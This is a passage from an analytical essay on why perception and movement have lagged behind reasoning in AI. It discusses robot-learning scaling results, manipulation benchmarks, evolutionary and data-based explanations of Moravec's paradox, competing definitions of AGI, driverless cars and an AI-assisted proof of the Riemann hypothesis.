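D is the number of recorded movements in the first stage of training, and L is the error in predicting the next movement after further training on a particular job. D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. Generalist found that the error fell with more data in all 16 groups of tasks it measured, and success rates on real robots rose too. Networks with 1 billion weights soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

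The formula has no term for irreducible error, although some error is unavoidable because two people never fold a shirt in quite the same way. Leaving out this term can distort the exponent, as with the early curves for language models. Prediction error also doesn't directly measure whether a robot succeeds at a task. A robot hand that is slightly off course can reach a position that no demonstrator was ever in, where the model's next prediction may be much worse.

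In the same announcement, Generalist declares that "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The curve shows that more data still helps, so Generalist presumably means that it can now collect as much as it needs, at more than 10,000 hours a week.

Figure reports that its model also predicts movements better as the amount of human video grows, but its comparison in the 30 homes is stronger evidence because the company counted finished chores. Figure trained two networks with the same design on the same recordings of the three chores. The one that started from random weights succeeded in 9% of attempts, and the one first trained on Index succeeded in 56%. The improvement did not depend on a faster processor in the robot.

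However, the pretrained network had far more compute as well as more data, so the test doesn't separate their effects. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on human movement, since the other network had no general training, even on ordinary pictures. Both companies measured their own products, and nobody else has yet repeated the results.

### Separating grasping from memory and reasoning

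A robot may fail to fetch a mug because its grip is clumsy or because it went for the wrong mug. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) designed tests to tell these causes apart. They had five openly available models control a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper in about 1,000 indoor scenes. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on any of the eight tasks.

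In one task, the robot had to pick up an object surrounded by others. The best model succeeded 18% of the time. The success rate with five or more objects close to the target was less than half the rate with none, mainly because the robots reached for the wrong object. Another task required a suitable grip, such as holding a hot pan by its handle. The best model succeeded 26.6% of the time. Success roughly doubled when any grip counted, so the robots could often grasp the object but could not reliably choose the right place to hold it. Telling the robot to use the handle made little difference.

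The memory test resembles a game that babies can usually play by about their first birthday. The robot sees a ball under one of two raised mugs, the mugs drop, and the robot has to lift the mug covering the ball. The models almost never succeeded, because they act on the current picture and keep no record of earlier ones.

Guru and colleagues then tried a different grasping program. When it chose a mug at random, it succeeded 17.3% of the time. A random choice is right half the time, so the program must have lifted a mug in about 35% of attempts. When a second model remembered the ball's position and pointed to the mug, success rose to 28.2%. If the grip was equally good, the robot picked the right mug about 80% of the time, and most of the remaining failures were in grasping.

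A conventional planning program that knew the exact position of everything solved all the scenes, because the researchers had kept only scenes it could solve. Its success still shows that the arm and gripper were good enough for the tasks. The limit of about 20 seconds on simple picking tasks may have caused some failures, but a lack of speed doesn't explain reaching for the wrong object.

Guru and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause. All five models had trained on DROID, and in a sample of 396 of its recordings, only about one in six had four or more objects near the target. The models also tended to succeed in the same scenes. Three of them all succeeded in 38 of 1,000 scenes, compared with 5.5 expected by chance. This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because any set of models would tend to succeed in the easier scenes. The tests left out the newest models from Figure,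 Generalist and Physical Intelligence, which may do better.

### The likeliest limit

*NeuroAI and Beyond* argues that the problem is more fundamental, because robots have the wrong kind of body and learn in the wrong way. Animals' brains and bodies evolved together. Tendons store and release energy with little help from the nervous system, and a fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre. Most robots are rigid because rigid parts are easier to describe mathematically. Separate teams often design a robot's body and its controller. A child spends months picking things up before learning the word "heavy", whereas most AI systems learn from recordings of what others did. The paper notes that no robot can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, and concludes that scaling alone is unlikely to close the gap.

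This may be right about omelettes, but two results above count against it as an explanation of simpler failures. The planning program solved all of Guru and colleagues' scenes with a rigid arm and two fingers. Figure's pretraining raised success more than sixfold without changing the robot's body or the network's design.

For everyday chores, the most likely limit is a lack of data covering enough different homes, objects and kinds of clutter. For fine work such as striking matches or doing up buttons, the limit may well be touch, because ordinary video doesn't record the forces on a fingertip. The lack of memory is a flaw in the method, and probably one of the easier ones to fix. Raw speed is the least likely limit, since most of these robots had minutes to finish jobs that weren't urgent and still got them wrong.

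Language models make it less certain that a lack of data is what holds robots back. GPT-6.2 Astra is better at controlling robots than its coding skill would predict. According to Playground, OpenAI and its competitors have probably begun to train their models for this, but public results don't show what that training involved. If it took little robot data, the shortage that Goldberg measured may matter much less than he thought.

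## Explanations of why easy human skills are hard for machines

Machines lacked something different for each of these skills, from knowledge of ordinary rooms to practice on uneven ground. But people find them all easy, and machines learned them all late, which suggests a common cause. Researchers have proposed several. Before comparing them, we need to know whether there is a pattern to explain.

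### Narayanan's four groups of tasks

Narayanan's essay on AI as Normal Technology sorts tasks by how hard they are for people and how hard they are for machines. These are some of his examples:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy for people | Judging how bright a picture is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts |

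Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hopeless for both. They study tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, such as soccer, because people show that such tasks can be done. They also study tasks that are hard for people but easy for machines, such as web search, because machines that do them are so useful. Only these two groups of tasks fit Moravec's paradox.

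Moravec's paradox could seem more common than it is if researchers mostly discuss the tasks that fit it. Suppose that, of 1,000 tasks, 400 are easy for both people and machines, 400 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people, and 100 are easy only for machines. Difficulty for people is then a good guide to difficulty for machines, because the two agree on 80% of tasks. But if researchers discuss all 200 tasks where the two differ and only one in twenty of the other 800, then 83% of the 240 tasks they discuss will fit the paradox.

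So selection could produce the whole pattern. To find out whether it did, we need tasks chosen for reasons other than fitting that pattern. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested people and models on visual puzzles such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. The gap is large, but researchers tend to build such tests because they expect models to fail them, so the result doesn't show how typical these puzzles are.

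### Tests on a wider range of tasks

Economists use simple, tedious tasks to measure how hard volunteers will work. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tried these tasks on language models. The models got 100% on addition, which economists have traditionally considered demanding, but did poorly on less demanding visual searches such as counting zeros. AI researchers' choice of tasks can't explain this pattern, since economists had picked them for a different purpose. But the models also had trouble with Sudoku, which many people find hard.

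*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gave models 108 long computer jobs, such as filing an expense claim, and compared the results with how long each job takes a skilled person. Of the jobs that take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for the models, meaning that they earned less than 30% of the available credit. This is the opposite of Moravec's paradox. But of the jobs that take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the models and 44.4% were hard. The designers wanted a difficult test, which may partly explain why so few of the short jobs were easy.

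One of the jobs involved closing a pop-up window that kept moving. The model took a screenshot, worked out where to click, and clicked where the button had been. A faster model would have a better chance at this job, just as speed would help a robot that is tipping over. But only six of the 108 jobs had a screen that changed in this way.

*CogToM* (2026) found a similar mixture in questions about what other people know, want or can perceive. It compared how often models were right with how often two experts agreed on the answer. The two figures were close for most types of question. The main exceptions were types on which the experts agreed more than 90% of the time but the models averaged only 30% to 80%. Questions about perception had some of the lowest scores. Agreement between experts is a crude measure of difficulty, because two experts can agree on the answer to a hard question.

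METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines a model's "time horizon" as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In software, tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. But METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. A model that could do half of the software tasks that take a person 100 minutes could do half of the visual tasks that take a person only one to two and a half minutes. The visual time horizons were growing about as fast as the others, but were roughly two years behind. Self-driving was improving more slowly.

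These results support part of Narayanan's objection. Within one kind of work, tasks that are hard for people are usually hard for machines too, so Moravec's paradox is not a general law. But across different kinds of work, machines are further behind people at seeing and moving than at reasoning about text, and this narrower pattern needs an explanation.

### Moravec's evolutionary explanation

Moravec attributes the difference to evolution having improved our eyes and limbs for far longer than our ability to reason. In *Mind Children* he called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". By the rough estimates in *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000), people invented bookkeeping and similar procedures within the last ten thousand years, while their social instincts developed over several million years and the machinery for seeing and moving over hundreds of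 millions. Animals that saw or moved badly tended to die young, so the surviving designs are very good.

This explains why people are good at seeing, but not why they are so bad at arithmetic, which a seventeenth-century calculator could do with a few cogwheels. Moravec's answer is that a clerk doing arithmetic has to use a brain that evolved for other purposes. The clerk recognises digits much as a gatherer recognises berries, and has to ignore the noises, smells and anything else that a forager's brain is quick to notice. A gatherer who drops a berry loses very little, but a clerk who misses a digit can ruin the whole calculation. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of pi after years of calculating by hand, and the digits after the 527th were wrong.

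*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) applies this to chess, arguing that people in general are bad at the game and that the world's best player seems brilliant only because we compare him with other people. If so, the effort a task takes reflects how well it suits our ancestors' way of life, and is a poor measure of how much calculation it needs.

In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec predicted that robots would develop in roughly the order that animals did, which is nearly the reverse of the obvious prediction that machines will acquire the oldest skills last. Vacuum cleaners that found their own way around would come first, followed by household robots with the flexibility of a reptile. Later robots would learn from experience like mammals, then plan like small primates, and finally reason like people. He thought that reasoning programs would continue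 to lack broad common sense, because human reasoning depends on the older skills.

Robot vacuum cleaners arrived, but programs that could hold a conversation came next, well before any robot that could do most household chores. Moravec was thinking of hand-written reasoning programs such as Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s to write down common sense as explicit statements. Language models are learned rather than hand-written, so they don't prove him wrong about Cyc, but they do show that his explanation was a poor guide to what would come next. It gives a reason why evolutionarily old skills are hard for machines, but leaves open whether a machine can acquire newer skills without them.

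His forecast is also evidence about speed. He expected that robots would need about ten billion calculations per second to do most simple chores, which he estimated to be roughly the power of a lizard's brain. The fastest home graphics cards now do about ten thousand times as much arithmetic, and household robots still often fail.

### Erdil's version: age, selection and data

Erdil thinks Moravec was partly right, but that a skill's age alone doesn't explain how hard it is for machines. Basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can. Erdil argues that an animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species communicates badly, so natural selection did little to improve communication until human culture began to develop quickly.

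On his account, a skill is hard to replicate in machines if it is old and being better at it made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Both conditions matter because selection is slow. Even in a laboratory, where antibiotic resistance is extremely valuable to bacteria, the resistant ones can need hundreds of generations to take over. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Machines can partly make up for a worse method if they can train on much more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, as they can with language.

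Erdil also asks what evolution could have passed on. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so storing the strength of each one in a single byte would take 100 trillion bytes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which is one of four, so it takes two bits per letter:

3 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 750 million bytes

Erdil puts the genome at 400 million bytes, but with either figure, the brain's connections would need more than 100,000 times as much space as the genome has. Genes therefore can't list the strengths of the connections, but they can specify how the brain is laid out, how it learns, and some instincts. Erdil concludes that evolution is more like designing a network than training one, and that the training happens afterwards, in each child.

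Moravec wrote that the brain contains a billion years of experience of the world. If most of that experience can't fit in the genes, machines may be held back more by the lack of a good way to learn than by the lack of inherited knowledge.

The genome could still hold a lot of knowledge. AlexNet's 60 million weights, at four bytes each, take up 240 million bytes, about a third of the genome's capacity. Most of the genome serves other purposes, but a useful network can be much smaller than AlexNet. Foals can walk within hours of birth, which leaves them very little time to learn by practice.

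Erdil judges how strongly evolution has improved a skill by how much people differ in it, because strong selection tends to remove such differences. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician may well produce ten times as much research as another. People tend to call a task hard when the best performers are far ahead of everyone else, so they consider mathematics hard and walking easy. Erdil predicts that machines will do a task sooner the further the best people are ahead of the typical person after equal training.

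This is a rough guide at best, and Erdil treats it as one signal among many. Violinists differ enormously in skill, and the violin is far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone to play it. But playing it takes very fine finger control, a much older ability that a robot has to master before it can attempt the violin.

In December 2024 Erdil predicted that machines would take over software engineering, the abstract parts of research, digital art and much of high-level management before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. AI has since advanced quickly in software and mathematics, as he expected. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) applied Erdil's ideas to about 19,000 tasks from American jobs. Each task's score depended on how much workers differ, how much data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and whether the brain has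 a better method than machines do. Management and science scored as the easiest to automate, and maintenance, farming and construction as the hardest.

This agrees with Erdil's list, but it is a weak test of his theory. Three language models assigned the scores, and their instructions included examples, such as debugging software for a task with plenty of data. The index shows what follows if we accept the theory. A stronger test would compare the scores with what machines can do.

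### What people wrote down

Another explanation, which doesn't depend on evolution, is that machines have less data to learn from about movement than about thought. People have been writing down their thoughts for thousands of years, and much of this writing is now online. Nobody has a similar record of the commands their brain sends to their muscles, and nobody could write one if asked. Economists call this inability to explain our own skills Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that we know more than we can tell.

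The explanation also works for hand-written programs such as Slagle's, which used rules that were already in textbooks.

Some knowledge may be missing from text because it is too obvious to mention. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) argues that babies have "core knowledge", such as that an object still exists when out of sight, before they could have learned it through language. Language models have to learn their abilities mainly from text.

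In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 230 models that accept pictures as well as text. Their 1,503 questions covered 12 abilities, from those that babies have to those that develop much later, such as working out how a machine operates. The models did worse on the early abilities than on the later ones, while people did well on both. Increasing model size also improved performance on the early abilities less than on the later ones, or not at all. When the researchers changed pictures so that a different answer became correct, they found that larger models still relied on shortcuts.

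Those models are now old, and scores on the similar BabyVision test rose sharply in the first half of 2026. But the result is what we would expect if models learn mostly from writing, because people rarely write down things that even babies know.

If missing data is the cause, machines should acquire a skill once researchers supply the data. This happened with labelled photographs in 2012, and Figure's home trials suggest it may also be happening with household chores. In both cases, however, computing power increased along with the data.

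A lack of data also doesn't explain why children need so little of it. The evolutionary accounts help explain this, since a child inherits a body and a way of learning that suit the task. The evolutionary and data accounts could both be true, because the first explain why people find these skills easy and the second explains why machines find them hard.

### The order in which the skills arrived

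A good explanation should fit the order in which machines acquired different skills. All of these explanations fit the arrival of fluent chatbots before household robots, because language evolved more recently than movement and is much better recorded. Two other comparisons are more useful for telling them apart.

| What happened | Age alone | Erdil's account | Available data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
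| Chatbots came before household robots | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Recognising objects came before fluent conversation | Does not fit | Fits only because of data | Fits |
| Fast running came before skilled hands | Does not fit | Fits only because of data | Fits if simulated practice counts |

Neural networks became good at labelling photographs in the 2010s, about a decade before chatbots became fluent. If skills that evolved earlier were harder for machines, conversation should have come first, because animals could recognise objects long before anyone could speak. Researchers had over a million labelled photographs by the 2010s, and image-labelling networks took far less computing power to train than chatbots.

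Running is a similar case. Humanoid robots have already beaten the human record for 100 metres, but they still have trouble with buttons. If difficulty depended only on how long ago a skill evolved, robots should have become skilled with their hands first. Vertebrates have walked on land for more than 300 million years, while the grasping hands of primates are probably about 60 million years old and toolmaking only about 3 million.

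Robots also learned to cross rough ground on four legs before they could do it on two, so the older skill again came first. This is because balancing on four legs is easier, regardless of how old the skill is. The evidence from rough ground answers a possible objection that running on two legs is only a few million years old and that the races took place on flat tracks.

The most likely reason for the difference between legs and hands is that researchers can simulate a foot on the ground far more realistically than fingers on an object. No one had recorded muscle commands for either skill, so the data account fits only if "data" includes practice that researchers can generate. With that definition, it fits all three comparisons. Speed then matters indirectly, because faster computers generate more practice but don't fix an unrealistic simulation.

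Narayanan disputes the evolutionary account's assumption that reasoning is easy for machines. He says early reasoning programs worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules, such as stacking blocks, and failed in the real world. In January 2026 he wrote that reasoning good enough to replace experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research was "still very much unsolved". He doesn't propose a different order in which machines will gain abilities, because he thinks nobody can reliably predict which will come next.

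That was before AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures later in the year, so he was probably too pessimistic about research that consists of proofs. But he had also suggested that machines reason badly where they can't get quick, accurate feedback on their answers. A computer can check a formal proof, but it has no comparable way to check a legal argument. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly reports that AI systems do worse on messier tasks. They also score substantially lower when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

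### Kokotajlo's argument about complex brains

Moravec and Erdil both assume that long evolution makes a skill hard to copy. In his 2021 essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, challenged the similar assumption, held by many people, that machines are far from matching the brain because it is so complex and poorly understood. He argued that evolution produces complex designs even where simple ones would do, because it modifies whatever already exists and does not select for designs that are easy to understand. A bird's wing is much more complicated than an aeroplane's, but engineers did not have to copy feathers and flapping to build a machine that flies.

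In terms of probability, a complex brain is weak evidence because we would expect to find one either way. Suppose that evolution would produce a complex brain with certainty if perception had no simple solution, and with a probability of 95% if it had one. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should then put the chance that there is no simple solution at

1 / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

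Learning that the brain is complex would have changed their estimate by about one percentage point.

The best reply is Erdil's comparison of brains with machines, which relies on how well the brain performs rather than how complicated it looks. People are still better at seeing and moving than AI systems that have used more computation and data. If the brain's complexity were only an accident of evolution, it should not give people this advantage. Aeroplanes also match only some of birds' abilities. They fly faster and carry more, but they cannot land on a branch in a gusty wind as a pigeon can. A household robot needs to be more like the pigeon because it has to cope with unfamiliar kitchens.

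This reply shows that the brain uses better methods than today's machines, but not that those methods have to be complicated. Erdil also notes that extra time for evolution helps only if a better design exists. Walking has fairly simple solutions, such as McGeer's machines without computers and Hwangbo and colleagues' small network. Nobody has found anything as simple for hands, so Kokotajlo's argument is more convincing for walking than for using hands.

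## From perception and movement to general intelligence

Seeing, hearing and walking all needed something besides speed, whether that was training, data or a suitable body. Step 4 of the argument extends this conclusion to human-level intelligence as a whole. Someone could defend this step by defining human-level intelligence to include these skills, by arguing that thought depends on a body, or by arguing that intelligence is a collection of separate mechanisms with no single level that speed could raise.

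### Definitions of human-level intelligence

If the definition of human-level intelligence includes walking, the conclusion follows immediately, so any disagreement is about the definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* compares several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The paper notes that "cognitive" seems to leave out walking. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has helped to write definitions with and without that restriction. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which can include physical ones such as a kitchen. But a 2025 DeepMind statement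 that Legg co-wrote describes AGI as at least matching people "at most cognitive tasks" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*).

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that AGI should match the mental versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities, each worth 10%, which include seeing, hearing and speed but not movement. A system could therefore score 100% without being able to lift a cup, but at most 80% if it could neither see nor hear.

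Other definitions depend on physical work. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who had worked on early robots, required machines to do the jobs people are paid for, including plumbing. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested testing whether a machine could make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. By contrast, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, counts only intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and notes that this leaves out most jobs.

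| Definition | Does it include seeing and hearing? | Does it include movement? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legg and Hutter (goals in many environments) | Yes | Yes |
| Nilsson (paid work) | Yes | Yes |
| Wozniak (coffee in a strange kitchen) | Yes | Yes |
| Hassabis (nearly any cognitive task) | Probably | Apparently not |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (ten abilities) | Yes, as 20% of the score | No |
| Mollick (intellectual work at a computer) | Only what the work requires | No |

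A definition of human-level intelligence that requires movement would exclude some intelligent people. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed for decades, would have failed the coffee test. A defender could answer that "human-level" refers to what people can typically do, but would then have to explain why we should judge a machine without hands differently from a person who can't use theirs.

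If the definition covers only cognitive tasks, it excludes movement but usually includes seeing and hearing. The argument then still shows that human-level intelligence needs more than speed. However, what machines lacked in seeing and hearing was largely knowledge that a network can learn from examples, so researchers already know how to work on the problem. Legg's 2025 wording requires even less, because a system that can't count hidden blocks could still match people at *most* cognitive tasks.

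### Does thought depend on a body?

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that robots can learn dexterity from video, made a more general case for giving intelligent machines bodies in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Like Moravec, he argued from the pace of evolution. Single cells took about three billion years to evolve into insects, while people went from the first farms to modern science in about ten thousand years. Brooks concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can sense its surroundings and move about well enough to survive. He therefore built robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors without a central model of the world. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places.

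Language models are evidence against this order, as they were against Moravec's forecast. But they learned from text written by people with bodies, so Brooks could reply that they depend on the results of those three billion years of evolution.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had criticised AI on similar grounds since the 1960s. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the last edition of his best-known book, he argued that people can tell what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and purposes. A chair is something to sit on only for creatures that get tired and whose knees bend the right way. A programmer could write down such facts, but the program would then need a rule for choosing which ones matter at the moment, another rule for applying that rule, and so on without end.

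This is a good objection to hand-written programs such as Cyc. It is weaker against neural networks, which don't choose among written rules. A network trained on millions of sentences about chairs can usually infer from a story that somebody needs a chair.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* tries to separate what a body provides from the body itself. Grounding here means tying symbols to something outside them that behaves consistently. For a program that manages files, the word "delete" is grounded if using it makes a file disappear.

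The paper defines intelligence as a combination of motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience, and argues that a program could have each without a body. Language models already predict text extremely well. Motivation requires a way to tell better situations from worse ones, and a score tied to real results can provide that. A program can learn about causes by acting on the internet and observing what changes. Programs have also learned chess and Go from the experience of playing them.

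The paper's example is a program that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It could sell code and small software tools, compare the returns, and do more of whatever paid best. But a human helper transfers the money and gets the program past websites that block bots, so some steps still rely on a human body. The argument also has a gap, because showing that a program could have each ability separately does not show that one program could have all four. The paper also concedes that machine intelligence will probably appear first in something with a body, because a sufficiently complex simulated world is hard to build.

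People with severe impairments from birth provide more direct evidence. In *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), the neurologist Oliver Sacks described a woman he called Madeleine, who was blind from birth and had cerebral palsy. She had never used her hands, even to read Braille, so most of what she knew came from other people talking and reading to her. At sixty she was eloquent and exceptionally well informed.

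The sociologist Harry Collins used Madeleine's case against Dreyfus, arguing that a person can acquire a society's knowledge through its language, with very little physical activity. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had feelings and a body, with an inside and an outside, that other people could move around the world.

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind child's language in *Language and Experience* (1985). When told to look up, blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back, but the blind girl kept her head still and raised her hands. She had never seen anything, but she had given "look" a sensible meaning, which was to explore by touch.

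These cases are strong evidence that thought does not require any particular sense, or much practice at using one's hands. They are weaker evidence about machines, because Madeleine and the blind girl had human brains, which evolved to control bodies, and both could hear and feel.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *WIRED*, uses speed to argue that bodies matter. In theory, any general-purpose computer with unlimited time and memory can carry out any computation, so it could do whatever a brain does. Kelly (2017) objects in *The AI Cargo Cult* that real thinking has deadlines. He concludes that only living tissue much like ours could think very much as we do, and adds that we think with our whole bodies, including the nerves in the gut. But a deadline only requires a machine to be fast enough. ANYmal's processor has almost nothing physically in common with a dog's nervous system,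 yet both can react quickly enough to keep a four-legged body upright.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

Kelly says that the idea of intelligence as a single quantity treats it like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end. He points out that nobody has managed to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus on such a scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond most people.

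Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the point more precisely. To give a system one score for intelligence, somebody has to list the kinds of task, test the system on each, and decide how much each kind counts. They argue that any such weighting is arbitrary, because another that is equally reasonable will give a very different result. Two imaginary systems show how this can happen:

| | Proving theorems | Using hands | Average with equal weights | Average with theorems counting for 80% |
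| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 95 | 20 | 57.5 | 80 |
| System B | 60 | 70 | 65 | 62 |

System B is more intelligent with equal weights, and system A is more intelligent if theorems count for more.

Legg and Hutter did propose a general rule for choosing the weights:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is how well the system does in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that could simulate that environment. Simple environments therefore count for much more than complicated ones. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. If simulating a kitchen takes 1,000 bits more than simulating a simple game, the kitchen counts for 2^1,000 times less. So although this definition includes physical skills, it gives them almost no weight.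 Program length also depends on the programming language, so the weights are still partly arbitrary.

A machine that beat people at every task would be more intelligent however we weight the different abilities, so Kelly goes too far when he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He doubts such a machine will exist, because engineers always have to trade one ability against another and no industrial machine can do everything an average person can. But engineers face that trade-off only when resources are fixed. A machine with much more memory and compute than a brain might be worse at each task than a specialized machine with the same resources, and still be better than a person.

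*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) presents both sides of a debate on the same question between Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Pinker called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He suggested defining intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, which would mean that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. For example, a clever strategy for winning a basketball game is stupid if the team is trying to lose.

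Aaronson admitted that he had no definition, but offered an example. Suppose an AI could say whatever Albert Einstein would have said, while thinking a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. These times are roughly right, since Einstein took about a year to discover the first and another ten to discover the second, and a thousandth of those periods is nine hours and less than four days. Aaronson thought that thousands of such minds working together would leave people little intellectual work to do.

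Pinker replied that Einstein was not brilliant at everything, citing Einstein's belief that only a world government could save humanity. Pinker also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold speed-up would hardly help in searching through them. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories, a search a thousand times faster can handle theories only about ten bits more complex, because 2^10 is 1,024.

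Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through those theories, and that the speed would be added to that talent. He is right about his example, but it is another case of Bostrom's speed superintelligence, so it doesn't support the hope that speed will give a mind an ability it lacks.

Pinker's other objection, that science needs experiments, is harder to answer. Faster thinking doesn't make particle accelerators or clinical trials run faster. If a discovery takes one year of thought and one year of experiments, thinking a thousand times faster reduces the total from two years to just over one. Kelly makes the same objection and calls the belief that faster thinking is enough "thinkism".

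In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker accepted that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and that psychologists can summarise this in one number, called g. The writer Sarah Constantin asked why g couldn't go far beyond the human range. Pinker compared g to a magazine's overall rating for cars. A car with a better engine may also tend to have a better sound system, but the rating doesn't explain how either works, and nobody could build a "supervehicle" by extending it. He thought "superintelligence" was like "superpower", a word for many imagined abilities that have no common source.

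Aaronson's best reply was that one kind of machine, the computer, can play music, send messages, keep a calendar and do hard calculations, even though these abilities also seem unrelated. A sceptic in the nineteenth century could have asked why anyone would expect a single device to do them all.

Recent AI models give Aaronson's reply some support. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a general model, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the model is better at controlling robots even on tasks Anthropic never explicitly trained it for. In 2022 Pinker had asked who would care whether the best driving program was also a good babysitter. Generality now matters a good deal, because a general model can do better than most systems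 built only for robots.

If intelligence is many separate mechanisms, that supports step 5, because there would be no single quantity for speed to increase. But it also undermines attempts to reach that conclusion from robots, because a failure of one mechanism would be little evidence about the others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this consequence and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make. They argue that an image-recognition network that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, much as people do with optical illusions. They also warn against the opposite error of treating a high score on an IQ test as proof of broad ability.

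### Driverless cars

Pinker used driving to show how hard even one human skill can be for a machine. Driving has a simple goal, and its output is little more than steering, speeding up and slowing down. He had expected AI to overtake human drivers long before 2022, but that still seemed "years if not decades away", despite enormous investment. Aaronson replied that the best prototypes, such as Waymo's, already seemed nearly as safe as people, at least as taxis in a city that the company had mapped in detail. He expected regulation and public fear to delay their adoption even after they became safer than people.

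Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was already offering driverless rides in part of Phoenix when Pinker wrote. By the end of 2025 it was also carrying paying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. That year its researchers published a study of 56.7 million miles driven without a human and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same places.

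The company was measuring its own product, and the distance was too short to compare deaths. American roads have about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so about 0.7 deaths would be expected from human drivers over that distance. Even so, the estimate of "decades" was too pessimistic for taxis in mapped cities, though a car that can drive anywhere a person can, in any weather, is a harder goal.

Pinker's claim that progress came from engineering aimed specifically at driving is better supported. Waymo's cars rely on detailed maps and several kinds of sensor, and METR found that self-driving improved more slowly than AI's other abilities. A car must also react in time, so a faster onboard computer does help. In 2022, Aaronson thought a car with enough computing power to run the ideal network would be "a huge, bulky monstrosity", but he expected that problem to shrink predictably as chips improved.

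### Theorems without hands

The gap between reasoning and physical skill became much wider in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that helps mathematicians estimate how common prime numbers are. In August, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had produced a new result about the function. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced a proof of the hypothesis he had found with Claude.

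The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community checked it with several independent programs within a day and certified it as correct. People will need much longer to understand it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute expects that reaching a rigorous human understanding will be "arduous".

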